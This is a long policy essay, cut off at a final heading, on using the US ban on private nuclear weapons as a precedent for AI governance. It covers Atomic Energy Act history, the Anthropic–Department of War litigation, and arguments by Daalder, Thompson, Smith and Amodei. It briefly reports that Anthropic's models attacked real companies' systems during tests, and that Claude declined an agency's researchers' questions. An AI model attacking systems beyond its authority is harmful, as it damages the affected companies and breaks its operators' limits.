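# The US ban on private nuclear weapons as a model for governing AI

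## What US nuclear law forbids and what it permits

In the United States, it is a crime for any private person or company to build or possess a nuclear weapon. The ban is in the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The same Act lets private companies own and run nuclear reactors under licence, and the federal government hires private contractors to operate the laboratories and factories that make its warheads. Private companies therefore work in nearly every part of the American nuclear industry, but they may make weapons only for the government.

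Some writers on AI and some heads of AI companies cite the US ban on private nuclear weapons as the extreme precedent for governing advanced AI. They infer that the state should prohibit the most capable systems, own them, or take control of the firms that build them. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on how the nuclear rules work, and those rules are based on a physical fact about bombs.

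### Why a bomb needs a factory

A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, a substance whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms. Very few substances can sustain this chain reaction, and none can be mined ready for use. Uranium ore is fairly common, but about 99.3 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The fissile isotope, uranium-235, makes up most of the remaining 0.7 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so producing enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235, requires a plant that separates them by their slight difference in mass, repeating the same small step many times. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. U.S. federal law sets the threshold for "highly enriched"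 at 20 percent.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from intensely radioactive used fuel.

Either route takes a large site, specialised equipment, a lot of money and usually years of work. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first American bombs, spent most of its budget on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and far less on designing the weapons. Nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, even if they understand how one works. Legislators could therefore control the weapon by controlling this material and the few plants able to make it. Since 1954 the Act has used the term "special nuclear material" for plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, another fissile isotope, which reactors can make from thorium.

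### What an AI model consists of

An AI model of the kind in dispute consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers start with random weights and then train the model. In training, the model receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After trillions of predictions, the weights have settled into values that determine what the model does.

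Compute is the quantity of calculation that training or running a model takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, can take considerably more.

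The trained model is small by comparison. At two bytes per weight, its 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open weights, which anyone may download and run, and they cannot recall the copies afterward.

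Training a frontier model is a little like enriching uranium, in that both need a large, expensive facility. But copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas enriching a second kilogram of uranium takes about as much work as enriching the first.

### From monopoly to licences, 1946 to 1974

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the whole U.S. nuclear field under a new civilian agency, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). All "fissionable material" became the Commission's property. Laboratories could keep some for research with the Commission's permission, but they could not own it, and the Commission could distribute it only in amounts too small for a bomb. The Commission also became the sole owner of the plants that produced the material, except for research facilities that could not make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. Contractors could operate the Commission's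 plants, subject to inspection. Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making the material, and paid compensation for them.

The 1946 Act provided for licences for civilian use but left companies very little room. Except in the research and government-owned facilities that the Act allowed for elsewhere, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. That included running an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor, which makes plutonium. Before licensing any new kind of use, the Commission had to send a report to Congress through the President and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Data on nuclear power production were secret unless the Commission decided otherwise. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history from the present-day regulator,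 calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

Eight years later Congress opened nuclear power to private firms, mostly for reasons of foreign policy. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, according to Walker and Wellock. But officials worried that Britain, or worse, the Soviet Union, would get ahead in civilian reactors, and that countries short of energy would move closer to Moscow. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The 1954 Act let private firms build and own reactors with a licence from the AEC, and see much of the technical data that the government had kept to itself. By August 1955 only five companies or consortiums had announced plans for nuclear plants. The government still owned the fuel. The AEC lent it to reactor operators and, to encourage them, offered to waive the charge for seven years.

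Congress ended compulsory federal ownership of nuclear materials in 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The handover took most of a decade. Under the U.S. Code, the Commission could supply these materials to power-reactor operators only by sale after 1970, unless another law provided otherwise, and had to end the operators' existing leases by 30 June 1973.

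The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) let companies own the material but expressly preserved the government's existing power to regulate it. Licences still require that the material be distributed on terms such that "no user will be permitted to construct an atomic weapon". The purpose clause of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as later amended, provides for government control of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". For more than sixty years, the United States has thus required government control of a dangerous material but not government ownership. This bears directly on arguments that the danger of AI justifies nationalisation, the transfer of private companies or their assets to the state.

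The AEC made the weapons, promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. Walker and Wellock consider these duties incompatible within one agency. The Commission put its military and promotional work first, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety programmes. In one early case, it granted a consortium led by Detroit Edison a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, although its own panel of outside safety experts had reservations.

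Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* and divided its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and research. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, and the second became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The department has been responsible for the weapons work ever since, and the NRC does not regulate its defence facilities (NRC, *Governing Legislation*).

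A company that wants to run a civilian power reactor usually goes to the NRC, but the Department of Energy has also authorised a private reactor. In July 2026 it cleared Oklo, a private reactor company, to start up a test reactor in Texas. *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the authorisation came under the department's Reactor Pilot Program.

### The prohibited half and the licensed half

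The domestic regime that grew out of these statutes has five parts:

- The criminal ban, section 92 of the Act, forbids anyone outside the government's own programme to make, possess or use an atomic weapon.
- Material control obliges holders of special nuclear material to obtain a licence, account for what they have and guard it.
- Secrecy applies to Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that the Act defines by subject, whoever produced it.
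- State ownership keeps the warheads in federal hands, along with most of the complex that makes them, even where contractors do the work.
- Licensing opens reactors and other civilian facilities to companies that meet conditions of safety and security.

The Act bans private nuclear weapons in chapter 9 and covers reactor licences in chapter 10. In the U.S. Code, the two provisions begin with almost the same words. Section 92 makes it unlawful for any person to take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, except as section 91 provides. Section 101 makes it unlawful for any person in the United States to make, possess or use a reactor, or a plant that produces special nuclear material. It has the same exception, but also allows these activities under a licence from the Commission.

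The second exception is important because it allows companies to apply for a licence to run a reactor. Under the commercial licensing section in the U.S. Code (2015), the Commission "shall issue" licences to applicants whose project serves a useful purpose proportionate to the material it will use, who can and will observe the safety standards, and who agree to share technical information with the regulator. The Act sets other limits as well, but an applicant who satisfies them all has a claim to a licence, and the Commission may not restrict licences to a single favoured firm.

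No licence is available to a company that wants a nuclear weapon. The only lawful route is section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which authorises the government to produce weapons with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. A contractor at a weapons plant works under the government's authority and has no authority of its own to produce them.

US nuclear law prohibits some uses of uranium and plutonium and licenses others. The 1954 Act defines an atomic weapon by the principal purpose of the device, and the government can move material between the two uses. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, reported in May that five companies, including Oklo, had entered advanced negotiations over surplus plutonium from the weapons programme, which they want to turn into reactor fuel. A deal would give private companies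 access to weapons-grade plutonium for the first time. On 22 June, the Department of Energy (2026) said the talks were still under way.

Three Democratic members of Congress had warned in a letter that transferring plutonium to companies would raise the risk of proliferation, and that the United States could hardly discourage civilian plutonium abroad while using it at home. Experts also called the plan risky (Kovac 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). A licence can restrict what a company does with plutonium, but the plutonium remains usable in a weapon if someone steals or diverts it.

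Anyone who offers nuclear law as a model for AI has to say whether they mean its ban on private weapons or its licensing of civilian uses. A model based on the ban would bar private companies from building some class of AI system, however careful they were. Licensing would be much milder, since companies could build and own their systems once they met published conditions, and the regulator would have to approve those that qualified. The model could also be the law as it stood in 1946, which gave the government ownership of the whole field, including civilian uses. But Congress later abandoned that arrangement, allowing private ownership of reactors in 1954 and of their fuel in 1964.

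Nuclear law can treat power stations and bombs differently because they are different machines, but the same AI model weights may help one user repair a hospital's software and another break into it.

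## How the comparison is used in arguments about AI

Three different arguments about AI use the US ban on private nuclear weapons as a premise. Some writers conclude that the public should own the AI companies. Others conclude that a company building something so powerful must let the government decide how to use it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants moderate rules now and harsher ones if AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear material.

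### From danger to public ownership

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that if AI carries a risk too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to market competition, states should own and control it as they do nuclear weapons. He says governments do not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons because they carry that kind of risk. For the danger of AI, he relies on what its developers say, mainly Amodei, who had written that AI might come to resemble nuclear material. The essay appeared in August 2026, within days of Anthropic's disclosure that its models had attacked the systems of real companies during tests. Daalder suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits "sounds outlandish".

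*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the same danger and from distrust of the companies' owners. Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that cannot stay in the hands of "oligarchs". He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. But Ackerman writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. If the warnings are sales talk, AI is not a weapon of mass destruction. The case for public ownership then has to rest on the owners' wealth and dishonesty, and the ban on private nuclear weapons is not a precedent for nationalizing companies on those grounds.

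US nuclear law treats equally dangerous things differently. Daalder writes that the world settled on "the state, not the corporation, as custodian of the most dangerous material on Earth". That is true of American warheads, but Congress has let companies own the material under licence since 1964. Daalder's other examples also point towards licensing. Civilian nuclear power operates under inspection, and companies must put medicines through years of trials. In the United States, private firms own most of the reactors and the drugs, under conditions set by the state.

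Daalder needs a further premise to conclude that something dangerous should be publicly owned, for instance that it has no legitimate private use. That is true of nuclear bombs, so the public loses nothing when private ones are banned. But a frontier model writes software and answers questions for millions of customers, and a government that owned it would also take over that business.

Daalder concedes that nuclear weapons require fissile material, industrial plant and the resources of a state, whereas the barriers to advanced AI are "falling by the month". He takes this difference as a reason to hurry. It also weakens his proposal that Europe buy Anthropic, because Europe would own only one of several developers and the others could carry on. The American ban on private nuclear weapons, by contrast, applies to everyone in the country.

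Daalder's complaint about a double standard is harder to dismiss. If the people who build a technology think it could kill on a nuclear scale, the law should require a lot of them. He exaggerates when he writes that "we ask nothing", since California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to be open about safety, but those laws are mild compared with nuclear regulation. His complaint supports stricter regulation of some kind, and a licensing system would address it as well as public ownership would.

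### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The argument for government command grew out of a quarrel over a contract. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms ruled out two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February. (These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over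 Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

Amodei gave separate reasons for the two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current models were too unreliable to power them.

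On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic runs its models on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all military contractors, so strict enforcement could have ruined the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War the same day.

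Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March relied on two statutes, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how they differ. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court and got opposite results.

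In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and issued a permanent injunction. The government had by then handed over the documents meant to justify its actions, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record "slim". Lin found that the designation exceeded the adversary statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

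In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after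 delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority did not require a hostile motive, while Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as requiring malice.

Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

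The department can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, under which the government had tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### From power to government command

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, defended the logic of the government's position in March 2026, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. His argument has four premises:

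1. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran but not North Korea.
2. By Amodei's own account, AI is becoming a capability of this kind.
3. A company that controls such a capability is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. No state tolerates an independent power of that sort on its territory.

Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

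Thompson's argument is mainly a prediction about how states behave. He distinguishes it from the democratic argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, that elected leaders, not executives, should control the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey but calls his own point "much more basic and brutal". He wants Anthropic to survive and thinks Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond the law. But he mixes recommendation into the prediction by also objecting that nobody elected Amodei.

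The second premise draws on Amodei's remark at Davos in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was talking about exports to a rival state, not about who should control AI inside the United States, and Thompson acknowledges that he is taking the analogy literally. But the premise does not depend on one loose comparison, because Amodei also made the broader claim in a June 2026 essay that compares AI's effect on geopolitics with that of nuclear weapons.

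So far, neither of Thompson's two options has happened. Anthropic has not accepted the department's terms, and the government has not destroyed the company. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based partly on Reuters, reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous flotation. The next day Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms barred work that the military needs, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Thompson had allowed that current models do not rival the US military, so one year's events cannot refute a forecast about much stronger ones. They do show that a government can change suppliers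 while a court protects the rest of the company's business, though this will work only while several companies sell comparable models.

Nuclear law is a poor precedent for the separate question of whether the state ought to have authority over the use of a powerful technology. The President commands American warheads because the government owns them and nobody else may make them, so no private maker has ever negotiated terms of use with the Pentagon. Where the law does allow private ownership, the government's power to take command is narrow. Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the regulator order the operation of a licensed reactor on defence grounds, but only after Congress has declared a war or national emergency, and the government must pay compensation for any damage. In ordinary times, reactor owners decide whom to supply, even though reactors are also powerful and dangerous.

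TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Thompson also sees a difference between nuclear weapons and AI. The government paid for the Manhattan Project from the start. AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars a year and can raise that much only by selling to everyone, which makes the government one customer among many. Thompson thinks the approach used for nuclear weapons cannot resolve this tension.

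The argument that the military should decide how it fights does not depend on comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Joel Thayer (2026) makes the case without that comparison in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product leaves commanders uncertain whether the product will work. The same argument would apply to a radio supplier. It is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else who deals with the military.

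Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made roughly this distinction. He thought that the military should probably not accept policy limits from a contractor, and that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say so publicly. He wrote that by threatening to cut the company off from its other business partners, the government was telling every investor that it would ignore private property when convenient. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also noted that the department had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through normal procurement.

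The economics writer Noah Smith quotes Ball at length in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* but sides with Thompson. Smith says a state must hold a monopoly on force to make laws or protect anyone, so it lets citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs. Since people in the AI industry expect their systems to be at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, he treats a demand to keep full control of those systems as a demand to own a nuclear weapon. He dislikes Hegseth's methods and considers Amodei a friend, but he sees only two options, submitting to the state or trying to replace it.

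Smith then turns from the companies to their customers. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may soon let one angry person do enormous harm, for instance by arranging for a laboratory to make a dangerous virus. He asks why the law does not treat such agents as weapons. Part of his answer is that nobody has yet used one for a major attack, much as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 2001. He also points out that anyone can drive a car into a crowd, yet the law lets the public own cars because the economy depends on them. He accepts that barring ordinary people from AI agents would mean giving up large productivity gains. By his own account, then, the law considers usefulness as well as destructive power, and nuclear bombs are an unusually easy case because they are useless to private citizens.

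Other critics attacked Thompson's reliance on force. The blog Birchtree mocked his argument as "stop me, I've got the guns". That is a fair objection only if Thompson is justifying the government's conduct rather than predicting it. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, answered a different charge, that Anthropic's defenders were hypocrites. He argued that people may judge a decision both by who had the right to make it and by what it leads to, and that weighing the two against each other is clear thinking.

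In November the America First Policy Institute urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, using the company's own statements about the threat from frontier models against it (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If such warnings help the government win cases like this one, AI companies will have a reason to stop issuing them.

### From a future threshold to stricter rules

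In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei applies the comparison only to possible future systems. For now, he writes, the best analogy for AI is "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He therefore proposes compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and giving the government power to block their release. He adds that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as well as public safety, which might call for more aggressive measures. His example is severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse than a cyberattack.

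Daalder relies on this passage but omits its condition. In his closing question, he writes as if Amodei had already likened AI to a nuclear weapon. Amodei had put the resemblance in the future, and he warned lawmakers not to "get ahead of ourselves" for now. Amodei also rejects Daalder's conclusion. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

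His argument for waiting is that rules written too early address the wrong problems. When Anthropic fixed a list of requirements in advance for its voluntary safety framework, he says, ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while the list left out some of the largest risks. Anthropic could revise its own framework, but a statute is much harder to change. In 2023 and 2024 he therefore favoured laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

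Amodei partly sees the difficulty with waiting. In the same essay, he complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI may go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time. If the nuclear stage arrives that fast, a legislature that waits for it will act too late. He proposes laying the foundations early so that the response can grow quickly, but he does not say what measurement would show that AI had crossed the line, who would make it, or which powers would then come into force. Without those details, "stricter rules later" binds nobody, including Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules.

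The Atomic Energy Act has a procedure for a similar decision, whether to add a substance to the category of special nuclear material. Under section 51, the regulator must first find that the substance can release substantial amounts of atomic energy and that adding it serves defence and security. The President must agree in writing, and Congress gets thirty days to consider the addition. This procedure begins with a physical property that a laboratory can measure. There is no such measurement for "a threat to humanity", and experts who run the same tests on an AI model can disagree about what the results mean.

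Developers know their models best, but they have a financial stake in whether AI is declared a weapon. The government's handling of Anthropic shows the risk of leaving that decision to one official. Hegseth made his finding without the advance notice that the procurement law requires, and the appeals court called this a harmless error. A court that defers so heavily on a software contract would probably defer at least as much on a claim that AI had become a weapon. If Congress wants to write a nuclear-style stage into law, it could borrow the divided procedure of section 51, but it would need a different test.

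### What scholars take from the comparison

Researchers were drawing on nuclear history for AI policy years before these disputes. Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations, and those about extending existing laws or treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

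She sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- *Early development.* These studies look at the years around the first bombs, including failed efforts to keep the research secret and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control.
- *International security.* Here researchers adapt ideas about arms races and deterrence to rivalry over AI.
- *International institutions.* Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a possible model.
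- *Domestic safety.* This newer group studies the regulation of nuclear power along with aviation, medicines and finance.

None of the four is about the ban on private weapons. The domestic studies cover safety culture, regulators, liability and incident reporting at reactors. Daalder, Thompson and Smith therefore rely on a part of nuclear law that Hatz's account of the research barely covers.

Hatz mainly argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help researchers describe a rivalry precisely. Researchers can also learn from it when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many works on an atomic agency for AI, for example, explain why inspectors would struggle with software that changes quickly and that private companies control. The comparison also widens the range of policies that people will discuss. In the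 1940s serious people proposed that nations hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similarly bold plan for AI looks less absurd.

Hatz's claim about warnings holds up well, because it describes how a comparison works when someone tests it part by part and reports the failures. Her broader verdict that the analogy's scholarly usefulness is "clear" is less well supported. Her selection rules favoured authors who had already found something in nuclear history to recommend, and excluded some who discussed the analogy in general terms. Hatz does cite critics, and she passes on two cautions from the works she reviewed, that there has been only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it to see which policies mattered.

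Klyman and Piliero (2024) criticise the comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*. They accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, and that governments can therefore limit who trains the most advanced models, but they think the differences matter more. Private firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They also argue that civil and military nuclear programmes are fairly easy to tell apart, whereas no clear line separates harmless AI from harmful AI. They are right about AI, but they overstate how easy it is to separate civil and military nuclear programmes, as the current talks about turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel show.

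A comparison can also assume the answer to a question instead of arguing for it. One example is *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies and so has a financial interest in how the military buys technology. The essay imagines that in 1945 a private company, McBombalds, offers President Truman two finished atomic bombs on its own conditions, with a kill switch that disarms them near cities. It concludes that the only question left is whom to entrust with such weapons, and that America is "all we have".

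That conclusion depends mostly on the story's assumptions of a single supplier, an ongoing war and a product that can only destroy. In the real dispute, OpenAI signed a contract within hours, and the disputed software also had millions of civilian users. The story also leaves out legislation. Congress could restrict domestic surveillance by the military and forbid contractors to set their own limits on lawful operations. Thompson wants new surveillance laws, which fits poorly with treating the matter as a contest between a company and the state.

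The third use that Hatz describes is risky because a comparison that makes people willing to discuss bold international plans also makes extraordinary government powers sound normal. One way to check each argument is to replace nuclear weapons with another technology. Klyman and Piliero point to researchers who have listed 55 analogies for AI, so there are many to choose from. If aircraft replace bombs, Thayer's point about unreliable suppliers and Amodei's case for testing are as strong as before, but Daalder's conclusion fails because private companies build aircraft, including the ones that carry nuclear weapons.

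## The criminal ban on private atomic weapons, and what an AI ban would have to define

The ban that Daalder, Thompson and Smith rely on is one sentence in section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act. It covers almost everything a person could do with an atomic weapon, but very few objects meet the definition of "atomic weapon" it depends on. Congress could quickly copy the list of forbidden acts into an AI statute, but it would need much longer to define which AI systems the statute covers.

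### The offence

As it stands in the U.S. Code, section 92 forbids anyone to take part in developing an atomic weapon. It also forbids anyone to manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, receive, possess, import, export or use one, or to possess one and threaten to use it. Any one of these acts is enough for a conviction. An engineer who knowingly works on a bomb can be guilty before it is finished, and a warehouse owner who knowingly stores a finished bomb can also be guilty.

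The U.S. Code defines "person" to include companies, public and private institutions, the states, foreign governments and every federal agency except the Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Department of Energy. Even the Army would break section 92 if it built a warhead on its own initiative. Section 92 exempts only work under section 91, which covers the government's own weapons programme.

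In section 92, Congress left unchanged both the licensing rule for reactors and section 31, which directs the Commission to keep research going at private and public institutions on subjects that include nuclear processes and military uses of radioactive material. The ban therefore doesn't prevent a university physicist from studying fission under a federal grant.

The word "knowingly" sets the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. In American criminal law it usually means the defendant was aware of the facts, here that the object was an atomic weapon. "Willfully" usually means the defendant also knew the act was illegal. Until 2004 a conviction under section 92 required a willful violation, but now a knowing one is enough.

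That change came in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The same statute dealt with portable anti-aircraft missiles, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, and the smallpox virus. Congress added three acts to the list in section 92: taking part in developing a weapon, using one, and possessing one and threatening to use it. The section had not mentioned use before. Congress also removed a condition that had limited the ban on receiving a weapon to interstate or foreign commerce.

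The 2004 Act also extended the ban to conduct outside the United States, as long as the case has some connection with the country. The ban applies if the offence affects American commerce, an American commits it abroad, the victim is an American abroad, or the target is property the US government owns or uses. It also covers anyone who helps or conspires with a person it already covers. It does not cover a foreigner who builds a bomb overseas with no such connection. In 2023 Congress added to the section the much smaller offence of blocking a vehicle that carries nuclear weapons or material, with a maximum fine of $1,000.

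The 2004 Act's biggest change was to the penalties. Under the U.S. Code's penalty provision, anyone who violates the ban on atomic weapons, or attempts or conspires to violate it, faces 25 years to life in prison and can be fined up to $2 million. The minimum rises to 30 years for someone who uses a weapon, tries to use one, or possesses one and threatens people with it. If anyone dies as a result, the sentence is life. Before the amendment, the maximum was ten years, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The 25-year minimum now applies regardless of intent to do either.

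### What counts as an atomic weapon

Section 11(d) of the Act defines an atomic weapon as any device using atomic energy whose "principal purpose" is to be used as a weapon or to develop a weapon, prototype or test device. Atomic energy means energy released by fission or other nuclear transformation. A missile that carries the device is not part of the weapon if the two can be separated.

This test is about the device, so prosecutors do not have to show that its maker wanted to hurt anyone. A collector who built a working warhead to keep in a vault would almost certainly be guilty, because a warhead is designed as a weapon whatever its owner plans to do with it. Purpose still matters when an explosive is built for civilian work. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the US government tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. A company that built one for such work could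 argue that it was not a weapon under section 11(d), but the company would still break the law if it had no licence for the plutonium or enriched uranium inside.

Congress wrote this definition itself and left the courts to apply it. It gave the regulator much more discretion over reactors. The Act's term for a reactor and similar equipment is "utilization facility", which covers any equipment the Commission determines by rule can use special nuclear material on a scale that matters for security or public health. The Commission can therefore change which equipment needs a license as technology changes, but it has no such power over what section 92 bans.

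Biological weapons needed another approach, because laboratories have to grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines and medicines. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), it is a crime to develop or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", and the maximum sentence is life. That phrase covers possession for anything other than preventive, protective, research or other peaceful purposes, so whether it is a crime to keep a particular microbe can depend on the owner's purpose. In 2001, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

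Smallpox is the exception. The 2004 Act made it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire or possess the variola virus, which causes the disease, and set the same penalties as for atomic weapons. A peaceful purpose is no defence unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services has authorised the work. The Act defines the virus without reference to purpose, as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of the variola major strain that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. The 85 percent threshold allows prosecutors to bring a case over a modified virus without showing that it infects people.

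American law has bans that depend on what a device is for, why someone holds a substance, or what the substance is or can do. People who want to ban some kinds of AI have tried versions of all three.

### The prosecution of Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

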